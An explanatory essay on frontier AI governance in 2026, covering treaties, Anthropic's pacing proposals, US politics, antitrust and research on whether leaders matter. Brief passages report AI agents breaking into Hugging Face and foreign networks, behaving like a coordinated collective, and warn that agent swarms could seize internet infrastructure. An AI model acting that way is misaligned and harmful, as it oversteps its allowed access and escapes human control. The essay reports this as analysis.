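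The UN Security Council discussed AI the same month. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio asked states to agree that no company or country should develop a system that could cause large-scale harm. He wanted developers to show independent experts that a system was safe both before training it and before releasing it. He also called for licences, compulsory liability insurance and a shared system for reporting incidents. Speeches to the council create no duties. The council can bind states by resolution, but the US and China can each veto one.

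Much of this work depends on a small group of people. Bengio, for example, helped write the EU's code, sits on the AI Office's Scientific Panel, chairs the international report and has addressed the Security Council. In each role he can change what officials believe or the wording of a text, but only the code has legal consequences, and those come from the Act.

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents, but a signatory that ignores these commitments risks only embarrassment. The Next Web reported at the time that the text set no deadlines or common risk limits, and that the US, China, Google and Meta had not signed.

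On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The prime minister's office says it would cover human oversight, independent checks, beneficial use and the disclosure of risks and incidents. It is only a proposal, so it binds nobody. Agreement would be harder to reach than among the Paris signatories, but more valuable, because the G20 includes both the US and China.

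Talks between those two countries matter most, because nearly all frontier developers are in one or the other. After a summit in September 2026, the US announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing incidents, according to Axios. In November Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen and said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, added that humans would always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America did not find this in any written statement from the talks. The talks have not created new duties for companies in either country.

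The incident channel at least gives negotiators something specific to work on. They could settle who calls whom, how soon, and whether an AI agent that breaks into a foreign network counts as an incident. Without such rules, one government might mistake a runaway agent for a deliberate attack by the other.

### Baruch in 1946 and Tolba in 1987

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. A group led by the diplomat Dean Acheson and the public official David Lilienthal proposed that an international authority control uranium and run all the dangerous plants, so that no state could secretly use one to make a bomb. President Truman asked Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the UN. Baruch added punishments for violators, and no member of the Security Council would be able to veto these punishments.

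The US would have given up its bombs only once the system was working, but the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed first and would not give up its veto. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

Acheson had objected to the punishments Baruch proposed. A negotiator who left them out might have kept the talks going longer, but Stalin was already building a bomb and had little reason to let foreigners run his plants. Having Baruch rather than someone else as negotiator therefore probably made little difference.

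Mostafa Tolba, an Egyptian microbiologist, had more success with the ozone layer as head of the UN Environment Programme. In 1985 states had agreed only to cooperate on research. By April 1987 they were negotiating cuts in CFCs, the refrigerants and aerosol gases that destroy ozone, but could not agree on how deep to go. Tolba called the heads of the main delegations into small closed meetings and put forward his own text. Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, describes this in his book *Ozone Diplomacy*.

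States signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 and agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They later decided to phase the chemicals out, and every UN member has since joined the protocol. Chesterman calls it arguably the most successful environmental agreement in history.

Tolba had no vote and could not order any state to do anything. His power came from choosing who was in the room and writing the text they discussed. But he also worked under much better conditions than Baruch:

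| | Atomic weapons, 1946 | CFCs, 1987 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who made them | One state, with a rival building its own | A few chemical companies, led by DuPont | A few companies, mostly in the US and China |
| What states had to give up | The most powerful weapon in the world | Chemicals that companies could replace | A technology that both governments want for economic and military reasons |
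| Evidence of danger | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | A hole in the ozone layer that scientists could measure | Break-ins by AI agents; experts still dispute the larger dangers |
| Gain from cheating | Possibly enormous | Modest | Possibly enormous |
| Cost of staying out | Little | Members restricted trade with non-members | Little so far |

Like CFCs, AI has few producers, but a state that holds back from developing it might lose a lot, as with atomic weapons. American CFC makers came to support an international limit in 1986, partly because they expected the US to regulate them anyway and did not want foreign competitors to be exempt. AI companies have similar reasons to want common rules. But CFC makers had substitutes to sell, and nobody yet has a safer kind of AI that does the same work, though LawZero's Scientist AI might become one.

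Two parts of the protocol could be useful for AI even if the rest of the comparison fails. Members can tighten the agreed cuts by a large majority vote that binds all of them, so they have not needed a new treaty each time the science changed. The trade restrictions gave doubtful states a reason to join, and an AI treaty could use access to chips in the same way.

Chesterman is less hopeful, arguing that major changes in international institutions usually require a crisis, as the founding of the UN required the Second World War. He accepts that states acted quickly to protect the ozone layer, but thinks AI is moving faster than climate change and that there is less scientific consensus about it and less willingness to cooperate. The incidents of summer 2026 have made governments more willing to talk, but not yet to accept binding limits.

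### Can governments still reach the companies that matter?

Chesterman also objects, more basically, that states' authority no longer matches where power over AI lies, because private companies make many of the most important decisions. He cites the 2024 Global Digital Compact, in which UN members committed to making their own technology laws comply with international law but only "call[ed] on" companies to respect human rights. A diplomat could spend a year improving such a text without changing what OpenAI or Anthropic does.

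Belfield argues that governments can still regulate the companies. Training a frontier model takes huge, visible data centres and a steady supply of advanced chips, so regulators need to watch only five to ten of the world's largest companies. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three manufacturers worldwide, whereas each item on the main export-control list for nuclear technology has between 6 and 59. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

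Belfield would use this to build up oversight in stages. Governments would first require companies to report large training runs and assess their risks beforehand. An international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear plants, would then check that each country's rules met a common standard. Countries that failed the check could not import advanced chips. He expects this to take years or decades.

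His argument depends on frontier models still needing far more computing power than anyone but their developers can buy, and he accepts that better algorithms could weaken it. OpenAI's cheaper model matched its earlier flagship at about 15% of the cost per task, which suggests that dangerous abilities may not stay expensive for long. Inspectors could monitor the first company to reach a new level of capability but might miss companies that reach it later.

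The more serious difficulty is political, because even a few visible companies are easy to inspect only if their host governments allow it. The US, which has most of the leading developers and chip designers, would have to let foreigners examine them and stop deciding on its own who gets the chips. China would have to open its companies too, in return for chips that it is trying to learn to make itself. The EU can question OpenAI and Anthropic without US permission because both companies want to sell in Europe, but it lacks this leverage over a developer willing to give up the European market.

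## How much power do AI companies and governments have over each other?

Nearly all frontier developers outside China are American, so they and the US government have the most to gain or lose from each other. The companies know more than officials about what their models can do, and they have money to spend on lobbying and elections. The government buys their products, controls exports and can investigate them.

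### Anthropic asks for binding rules

For several years Anthropic mainly asked for transparency laws, which require developers to publish their safety procedures and report incidents. In June 2025 Dario Amodei opposed a Republican plan to ban state AI laws for ten years and proposed a federal disclosure standard instead, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. The company also backed SB 53 and the RAISE Act. In an essay that SiliconANGLE (2026) covered in January, Amodei still described transparency as the right place to start.

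By June 2026 Amodei wanted much stricter rules, under which the US would regulate frontier models as it regulates aircraft, with compulsory testing and a power to stop the release of models that fail. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he argues that a detailed law in 2023 or 2024 would probably have created paperwork and missed the real risks, because nobody knew then what form the dangers would take. Mythos Preview's skill at finding software flaws persuaded him that the risks had arrived.

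The framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay applies to companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. It covers four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Companies would publish a risk report at least every six months and have an independent evaluator review it publicly. Fines would rise with a company's worldwide revenue and with repeated violations.

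Under one of the options Anthropic offers lawmakers, an agency could block a model only for specific reasons, such as a missing report, an unqualified evaluator, or a finding by the developer or evaluator that the model poses a significant catastrophic risk. If government testers thought a model could help someone shut down a power grid but the evaluator disagreed, the agency could not block the model on its own staff's judgment.

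Anthropic wants such limits so that officials cannot use safety as an excuse to punish a company they dislike. Its concern is reasonable, since the Commerce Department forced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline that same month without giving details of the danger. But the limits also make the choice of evaluator very important. Anthropic suggests an agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to companies at random, which would stop a developer from picking the most lenient one.

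### The calls for a slower pace

At Davos in January 2026, Amodei and Demis Hassabis said they would prefer slower progress but could not slow down alone. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* reports that Hassabis would probably support a pause if every company and country joined.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement made on 28 July by 1,171 employees of frontier developers, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI research. These tools might include ways to check how much computing power another company is using for a training run. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

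The statement does not yet ask anyone to slow down. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thinks this is why so many people could sign without agreeing on how dangerous current models are. The timing also helped, because OpenAI had disclosed a week earlier that its models had broken into Hugging Face (Metz and Ghaffary, *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*).

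On 12 September Amodei asked for the slowdown itself, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and the Hugging Face agents had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet's equipment and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

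In 2023, Amodei saw little sense in a pause because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He thinks an extra year or two now would greatly reduce the risk. He proposes first placing outside evaluators inside each company, then having companies in democratic countries coordinate, and finally seeking agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic could take only the first step alone.

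Sam Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed with Anthropic CEO Amodei the day he urged a slowdown in AI development (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*). But TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* noted that no company had named a model it would delay as a result.

Anthropic reported a delay in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five principles for a federal law and describes what the company is already doing about them. Some details below come from InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

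| Proposed legal requirement | What Anthropic does or plans | Federal position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments for internal training and use as well as release | Has begun to assess internal training and use | Voluntary |
| Testing by the government or licensed outsiders, with power to block a model | Takes part in voluntary testing | Voluntary tests of hacking ability |
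| Evaluators with access like an employee's | Has begun working with evaluators inside the company, but has not given them full employee-like access | Voluntary outside audits |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days before a stronger model helps to build its successors | Plans to try 14 days | None |
| No further training or use past set thresholds until safeguards catch up | Postponed initial training of its next model by at least six weeks | None |

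Anthropic plans to wait less than a quarter as long as the shortest wait it wants the law to require. This fits Amodei's argument that companies will accept more if their rivals have to do the same, but it also shows how little one company will risk alone.

The first two principles may be easy to evade. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts that anyone could write a risk-report rule that a reluctant company would find hard to game, and notes that major developers already test their models. The waiting period would be easier to enforce, because an evaluator inside the company could check when a model finished training and when researchers first used it.

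### What governments did in response

President Trump dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX" designed to help China, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026). Vice President JD Vance said the companies' request for regulation came across as "a bit of a Trojan horse". By contrast, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, called the September plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly.

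The White House did get a voluntary agreement, which six companies signed there on 29 September. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named with Trump's preferred term for AI, calls for four layers of control: monitoring of models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

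Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as making self-regulation Washington's official response to the summer's incidents. Amodei said it was only a start, while David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies had accepted responsibility.

Some members of Congress wanted to go further than Amodei. Representative Ro Khanna called for a ban on self-improving AI and for criminal penalties, according to ANI's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligence, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports.

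In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed that the Energy Department test the largest AI models before release and fine developers that refused, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Anthropic's support may help such a bill, but senators from both parties already wanted compulsory testing without the company's backing.

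A letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) on 4 September asked the companies to immediately negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework", on the grounds that AI was moving too fast to wait for governments. Eight days later, Amodei asked governments to help, saying the companies could not do it alone.

Eleven weeks after his September essay, Congress had passed no new law on the subject, according to an Axios column reprinted by Ya Libnan as *AI leaders beg* (2026). In *Washington's message to AI execs*, Curi (2026) reported in October that politicians saw the companies' leaders as a huge political liability.

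AI companies have had more success stopping policies than getting them adopted. In May, a few overnight objections halted the order on testing models. A new law needs majorities in both houses, usually 60 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature. An executive has to persuade far fewer people to block government action than to bring it about.

### Money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and investors funded both sides of the debate over AI regulation. The largest group against strict rules was Leading the Future, a super PAC, meaning it can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others, and said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. It wants a single national policy in place of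 state laws. Meta separately set aside about $65 million for state elections.

Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates of both parties who favour AI safeguards. Leading the Future, on the other side, raised about six times that amount in 2025, though Public First Action also sought other donors.

Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, who was running for Congress. An attack like this can affect policy even if the candidate wins, because legislators in other states who are considering a similar bill now know that sponsoring it could bring millions of dollars in hostile advertising.

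According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the Democrats won at least 250 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats in November. Wiblin thinks AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth biggest cause of the swing, so it is hard to credit either group's money with the result. The spending also did not make light regulation popular. Wiblin cites polling in which four in five Americans want safety rules even if they slow development.

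The result still matters for Anthropic's proposals. An AI bill supported by every Democrat in the Senate would need four Republicans to reach 60 votes, which Wiblin thinks is probably possible. Overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, including 11 Republican senators and about 40 Republican representatives. He expects more from measures that both parties already like, such as stronger export controls, and from bills Congress has to pass to keep the government running.

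### Is this regulatory capture?

Regulatory capture occurs when rules or regulators come to serve the regulated companies instead of the public. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) gives the example of the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which in 40 years never approved a new major airline. The article raises the concern that Anthropic and OpenAI want similar protection from start-ups and from Meta's open models.

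Sacks has made the charge most prominently. In a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he told Anthropic and OpenAI that they could slow down whenever they liked, because "You guys are the frontier". He said METR was too close to Anthropic's investors and staff to be independent. In response to the November essay, he added that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of regulation but makers of small custom models cannot.

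Fixed costs do favour large companies. If audits cost $20 million a year, Anthropic would spend about 0.06% of its revenue on them, at the rate it was earning in the first half of 2026. A start-up with revenue of $40 million would spend half of its revenue. But Anthropic's framework would exempt that start-up, along with nearly all the small models Sacks mentions. The framework would cover a newcomer with no revenue if it spent more than $1 billion a year on research, but the audits would then cost at most 2% of that budget.

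Two other parts of Anthropic's position do not fit the charge well. Anthropic opposes replacing stricter state laws with one weak federal law, and it opposes giving companies immunity from lawsuits if they obey the law. A company that wanted Washington to protect it would probably ask for both. The September essay did not mention product liability, as Townhall complained, but the June framework had already said that obeying the rules should not shield a company from liability, and Amodei repeated this in November.

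Other proposals would help Anthropic's business more directly. Amodei wants to stop sales of advanced chips to China and make it harder to train a cheap model on a better model's answers, which is called distillation. He made a serious security argument in CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, explaining that even as AI gets cheaper, whoever has more chips can still train a better model. But these measures would also hurt the Chinese companies that sell or give away the strongest low-cost alternatives to Claude.

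METR's independence can also be questioned, because some of the same wealthy donors have supported Anthropic and AI safety groups. But METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's risk reports, which suggests it doesn't simply serve the company. Sacks has his own interests, since he is a technology investor and lighter rules would help many start-ups.

Companies also benefit, less obviously, from controlling the agenda. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told AP that talk of human extinction draws attention away from present harms, such as the military use of AI. Anthropic replied that it had been asking for regulation for years.

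A rule that helps large companies can still be a good rule. Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*, a hostile opinion piece, points out that the big Chicago meatpackers supported federal inspection before the 1906 meat law because it helped them export to Europe. They also got taxpayers to pay for the inspectors, but Americans still needed safer meat. Evidence that Anthropic would profit from a law is therefore a reason to examine the law's details, especially who pays and who chooses the evaluators, but it does not settle whether the law is needed.

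### The dispute with the Defense Department

As a customer, the government can also pressure a company. In July 2025 Anthropic won a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million, and the department used Claude on classified networks. Anthropic's terms ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. He argued that the law and the military, not a supplier, should set the limits.

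Amodei refused, and on 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth said he would label the company a "supply chain risk", which the US normally does only to companies linked to foreign adversaries. The label put far more than $200 million at risk, because defence contractors might have to stop using Claude in their military work. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the department's classified networks. OpenAI said its contract also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but the company accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes".

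Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they looked like illegal punishment for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

The dispute shows that AI companies and governments depend on each other. The Defense Department gave itself six months to stop using Claude because it could not replace the model immediately. Anthropic lost a customer but kept growing, since businesses provided most of its revenue. A company that depended mainly on military contracts would have found it much harder to refuse. The military could still get a frontier model after Anthropic's refusal, because a competitor was ready to supply one.

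### Exports, investigations and requests

Export controls are the government's fastest way to put pressure on AI companies, as Anthropic found in June. They also affect chipmakers. In return for letting Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, Trump demanded 25% of the revenue for the US government.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) works more slowly. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, and CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios. The FTC has no special powers over AI, but it can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A company that advertises a safeguard to customers and then drops it without telling them may have deceived them, so the FTC could enforce some voluntary promises without a new law. Anthropic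 has said that the investigation could be costly and force changes to its models.

Officials sometimes ask companies to act without ordering them to. In early December the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography and leave any further work to a small team in contact with the agency. Both companies had found weaknesses in codes that protect the internet. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards, but they did not announce a pause.

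Such a request is harder to refuse in practice than in theory, because the companies need the government's goodwill on contracts, exports and investigations. They may also agree with the NSA that the work is dangerous, and outsiders can't easily tell which reason made them cooperate.

### Why the companies cannot simply agree to slow down

Sacks suggested that Anthropic and OpenAI could avoid building superintelligence by agreeing not to build it. Such an agreement would be risky under competition law, because the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Anthropic can delay a model by itself, but if it and OpenAI agree that both will delay, a court might treat the agreement like one between two manufacturers to hold back better products.

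Good intentions may not protect AI companies from antitrust law if they agree on when to train models. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected this defence because it rested on the idea that competition itself was harmful, and said that only Congress could make such an exception. Narrower cooperation, such as shared testing standards or warnings about attacks, is much safer legally than an agreement on when to train.

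Competitors may, however, legally lobby together for a law, even one that reduces competition, and can safely obey it once Congress passes it. This is one reason Amodei wants the government to mediate or at least permit talks about pacing. Under the White House accord, the companies are to meet regularly to develop standards, but a president's approval does not exempt them from antitrust law.

The legal risk is real. OpenAI representatives told reporters in September that the company had talked to Anthropic and Google about pausing development. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press. The subscribers will have to show that there was an agreement, and public support for the same idea from several executives is not enough.

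Amodei has asked for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while Altman has said that safety work does not need to wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce published the views of antitrust experts, most of whom opposed a formal exemption but wanted regulators to issue guidance. Guidance could come sooner than a law, but it would not stop customers from suing, so it would give companies little protection if they agreed on an actual delay.

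### People who move between companies and government

Companies and governments also influence each other by hiring each other's people. Several have moved from government to AI companies:

- Chris Lehane worked in the Clinton White House and is now OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. In September 2026 he published the company's call for compulsory national safety rules.
- Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025.
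- Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the Anthropic executive whose advice helped to shape SB 53, is a former California Supreme Court justice.
- Rishi Sunak, who set up Britain's AI institute as prime minister, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in 2025. George Osborne, a former British finance minister, joined OpenAI.

Others have gone the opposite way, including Geoffrey Irving and Paul Christiano, who joined the British and American testing institutes. Michael Kratsios was an executive at Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, before he took over the White House science office in 2025.

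Governments need people who know how companies build models, and companies need people who know how governments make rules. But officials may be lenient with a company they hope to join. Anthropic's framework suggests waiting periods before evaluators can take jobs with developers, and governments could apply the same rule to their own testers.

It is hard to tell whether companies pay former officials for their expertise or their contacts, because officials usually gain both in the same job. Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen separated the two in *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012) by studying how the revenue of Washington lobbyists who had once worked for a member of Congress changed when that politician left office. When a senator leaves, the lobbyist loses a contact in power but still knows as much about law and procedure.

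Lobbyists who had worked for a senator brought in 24% less revenue on average after that senator left office. The drop was immediate and lasting, and it was larger when the senator had been more powerful. This is hard to explain if clients were paying only for expertise.

The other 76% does not measure expertise, however, because these lobbyists still had other contacts and a reputation. The study measures what clients paid, so it does not show whether the contacts changed any laws. Marianne Bertrand, Matilde Bombardini and Francesco Trebbi reached a similar conclusion by another method in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (2014). When politicians moved to committees that dealt with different subjects, lobbyists connected to them tended to change subjects too. Bertrand and her colleagues also found some experts whom politicians of both parties consulted, but connections earned lobbyists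 a premium more consistently than expertise did.

Expertise may matter more in AI than in most subjects because so few officials understand frontier models. Irving's technical knowledge remained useful when Britain changed government in 2024. A former White House adviser who relies mainly on friendships with current staff could lose much of their influence at the next election, or sooner if those friends resign.

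## How much does it matter who holds the post?

People who take either route expect a company or agency to act differently with them in the post than it would with the next candidate. There are too few frontier developers and AI policy posts to test this statistically. Researchers have tested it for presidents, chief executives, founders and officials in other fields, where they can study dozens or even thousands of cases.

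### What a death or a transfer can show

Comparing results under different people is an unreliable way to measure how much the holder of a post matters, because results also affect who holds it. *National Leadership and Economic Growth* cites evidence that coups are less likely when an economy is growing well, and that US presidents are less likely to win re-election during a recession. A country that replaces its president in a slump will often recover under the next one, whoever that is.

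Unexpected deaths avoid this problem, because the timing of a heart attack or a plane crash has nothing to do with the economy. Suppose a start-up with sales of $10 million a year loses its founder in a road accident, and two years later its sales are $6 million. Over the same period, average sales at ten similar start-ups whose founders lived rose from $10 million to $11 million. The best estimate is that losing the founder cost the company $5 million a year in sales. A single company might have shrunk anyway, perhaps because it lost a big customer, so researchers need to study many such deaths for other causes to average out.

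Transfers let researchers follow one person through several posts. Suppose an official approves 80% of applications in an office where her colleagues approve 60%. She then moves to an office where her colleagues approve 40%, and she approves 60%. In both offices she is 20 points above her colleagues, so the difference seems to come from her. But if the second office picked her because it wanted more approvals, it might have approved more applications even without her.

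### Chief executives and founders

Large companies' decisions change with their managers. In *Managing with Style*, Bertrand and Schoar (2003) followed about 500 senior managers who had each spent at least three years at two or more large American companies. They predicted each company's decisions from its own record, its finances and the year, then measured how much the predictions improved when they included who the managers were. On average, including the managers explained at least four percentage points more of the variation in decisions. For research and development, the share explained rose from 78% to 83%.

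The managers also took their habits with them. If a manager's first company had spent more on research than its record predicted, the second tended to show an excess about two-thirds as large. In the three years before the manager arrived, the second company's excess had been less than a tenth of the first's.

The main weakness is that boards choose their managers. A board that has already decided to spend more on research may hire someone who did so elsewhere, and wait for that person to arrive before starting. Bertrand and Schoar therefore do not claim to have measured managers' causal effects.

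There is also a statistical problem. Adding hundreds of leaders' names to a model improves its fit even if the leaders had no effect, and the usual correction for this is too weak when good and bad years come in runs. Berry and Fowler (2021) showed this in *Leadership or luck?* by shuffling the order in which American mayors had served, so that many were matched with someone else's years in office. Even after the correction, the shuffled mayors seemed to explain 21% of the variation in employment within their cities.

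Berry and Fowler used a test that allows for runs of good years, and found little evidence that chief executives affect how well their companies perform. However, they did not test research spending. A run of good years at one company also cannot easily explain why a manager's habits reappear at the next company.

The evidence for founders is stronger. Becker and Hvide (2022), in *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance*, studied the deaths of nearly 1,500 entrepreneurs. According to CMA Australia's *Can a company survive the sudden death of an entrepreneur?*, their data covered 73,000 Norwegian companies founded between 1999 and 2015, and they defined a founder as anyone who owned at least 10% of a company at the start. The deaths mainly made small start-ups more likely to close. At larger ones they mainly affected growth, and sales were about 60% lower on average.

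A badly handled succession does not seem to explain the drop, because the death of a founder who ran the company did more damage than the death of a manager who had not founded it. The study's main weakness is that it measures the effect of losing a founder, not the effect of someone else having founded the company. A start-up whose founder dies may lose its best salesperson and the only person who knows its customers well.

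Planned replacements can have the opposite effect. In *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, Ewens and Marx (2018) studied American start-ups with venture capital. Those that replaced a founder did worse on average, but this may be because investors are more likely to replace the founders of struggling companies. To account for this, Ewens and Marx used changes in 14 states' laws on non-compete agreements, which stop employees from leaving for a rival. These laws affect how easily a start-up can hire an outside executive, whether or not it is struggling. Using this method, they found that replacing a founder improved performance. So a company can suffer badly from a founder's sudden death and still do better later under someone else.

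### National leaders and purchasing officials

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, collected data on 1,108 national leaders in 130 countries from 1945 to 2000. They studied 57 who had died in office from illness or accidents, and left out assassinations because economic trouble might have provoked them. For each death, they compared average economic growth in the five years before with the five years after.

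Growth varies a lot from year to year, so the two averages would differ somewhat even if leaders made no difference. The size of the leaders' effect comes from how much more they differed than chance would predict:

1. Annual growth in these countries had a standard deviation, a measure of its typical distance from the average, of about 6 percentage points.
2. By chance alone, the difference between two five-year averages would have a variance (the standard deviation squared) of 2 × 6² ÷ 5 = 14.4.
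3. Around the deaths the variance was 31% larger, an excess of about 4.5.
4. If the old and new leaders' abilities are unrelated, each leader accounts for half of the excess, or about 2.25. The square root of 2.25 is 1.5.

A leader one standard deviation better than average (better than about five in six leaders) adds 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. After ten years the country would be about 16% richer than under an average leader.

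Economic growth was as likely to rise as to fall after a leader's death, and the average change was close to zero. Mozambique's economy shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel and grew by 2.4% a year after he died in a plane crash in 1986. Other countries did worse after their leader died.

The main weakness is the small number of deaths, especially once Jones and Olken divide them into groups. They found a larger effect, 2.1 points, among 29 autocrats and could not detect one among 22 democratic leaders. A sudden death may also disrupt a government in ways an ordinary change of leader does not. Berry and Fowler avoided this problem by using all leaders from 1876 to 2010, and they also estimated an effect of about 1.5 points.

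Evidence that leaders matter in general does not show which leaders were good. In *Leader Value Added*, the economists Easterly and Pennings tried to estimate each leader's own contribution to economic growth, and only a few of the estimates were clearly different from zero. They found that a country's average growth under a leader is almost no guide to the leader's contribution. Likewise, a chief executive whose company has had few safety incidents may have been careful or lucky.

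Officials far below the rank of president also differ in effectiveness. Best, Hjort and Szakonyi (2023), in *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness*, analysed 16 million purchases by public bodies in Russia and found that the officials and organisations in charge of buying together accounted for 39% of the variation in prices paid for the same narrowly defined item. To separate the effect of officials from that of organisations, researchers need data on officials who buy for several organisations.

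The 39% covers officials and organisations together, not officials alone. The figure also depends on the method. Best and colleagues had earlier estimated it at 60% in one draft, and at just over 40% in a later draft that adjusted prices for quality. They also found that a rule favouring Russian suppliers improved results considerably, but only where ineffective officials applied it, so a policy's success can depend on who carries it out.

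### Officials at the International Monetary Fund

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments in financial trouble and attaches conditions to the loans, such as raising taxes or selling state companies. An official called a mission chief negotiates with the borrowing country and drafts the conditions. The IMF's board, which represents member states, has to approve them but seldom rewrites them. Most mission chiefs move to another country after two or three years.

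Lang, Wellner and Kentikelenis (2024), in *Biased bureaucrats and the policies of international organizations*, used these moves to study 835 mission chiefs and more than 15,000 conditions from 1980 to 2016. To predict the conditions in each country, they estimated how demanding its chief had been in all the other countries that chief worked on. For a chief who worked on Jamaica, Chile and Argentina, for example, they predicted Argentina's conditions from the record in Jamaica and Chile. Because the prediction comes from other countries, Berry and Fowler's objection about adding names to a model does not apply.

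A mission chief whose record was one standard deviation more demanding than average set about 6% more conditions, or roughly two more per programme. For conditions that raised taxes, the increase was about 13%. In Bolivia, a mission chief with a Yale degree negotiated a programme in 1998 with no conditions to expand markets. A successor trained at the University of Chicago, whose economists are known for favouring free markets, took over in 1999 and immediately added several, most of them to privatise state companies.

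The main weakness is that the IMF does not assign mission chiefs at random. Lang and colleagues found no sign that a country's economy or politics predicted the leanings of its next chief, but the IMF might match people to countries in ways the data do not capture. The study also measured what the officials demanded, which may differ from what governments then did.

The IMF's leaders seem to matter too. *Partisan technocrats* (Copelovitch and Rickard, 2021) reports that the IMF asks borrowers for less labour market deregulation when its managing director is left of centre. But the IMF has had only about a dozen managing directors, so it is hard to separate the effect of their views from the politics of their time.

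### Why the figures do not form a ranking

| Study | What it compares | Outcome | Main figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bertrand and Schoar | The same managers at different companies | Investment, research spending and other decisions | Managers explain at least 4 more points of the variation, on average |
| Becker and Hvide | Start-ups before and after a founder's death | Survival, growth and profits | Sales about 60% lower at larger start-ups |
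| Jones and Olken | Countries before and after a leader's death | Economic growth | 1.5 points a year for one standard deviation of leader quality |
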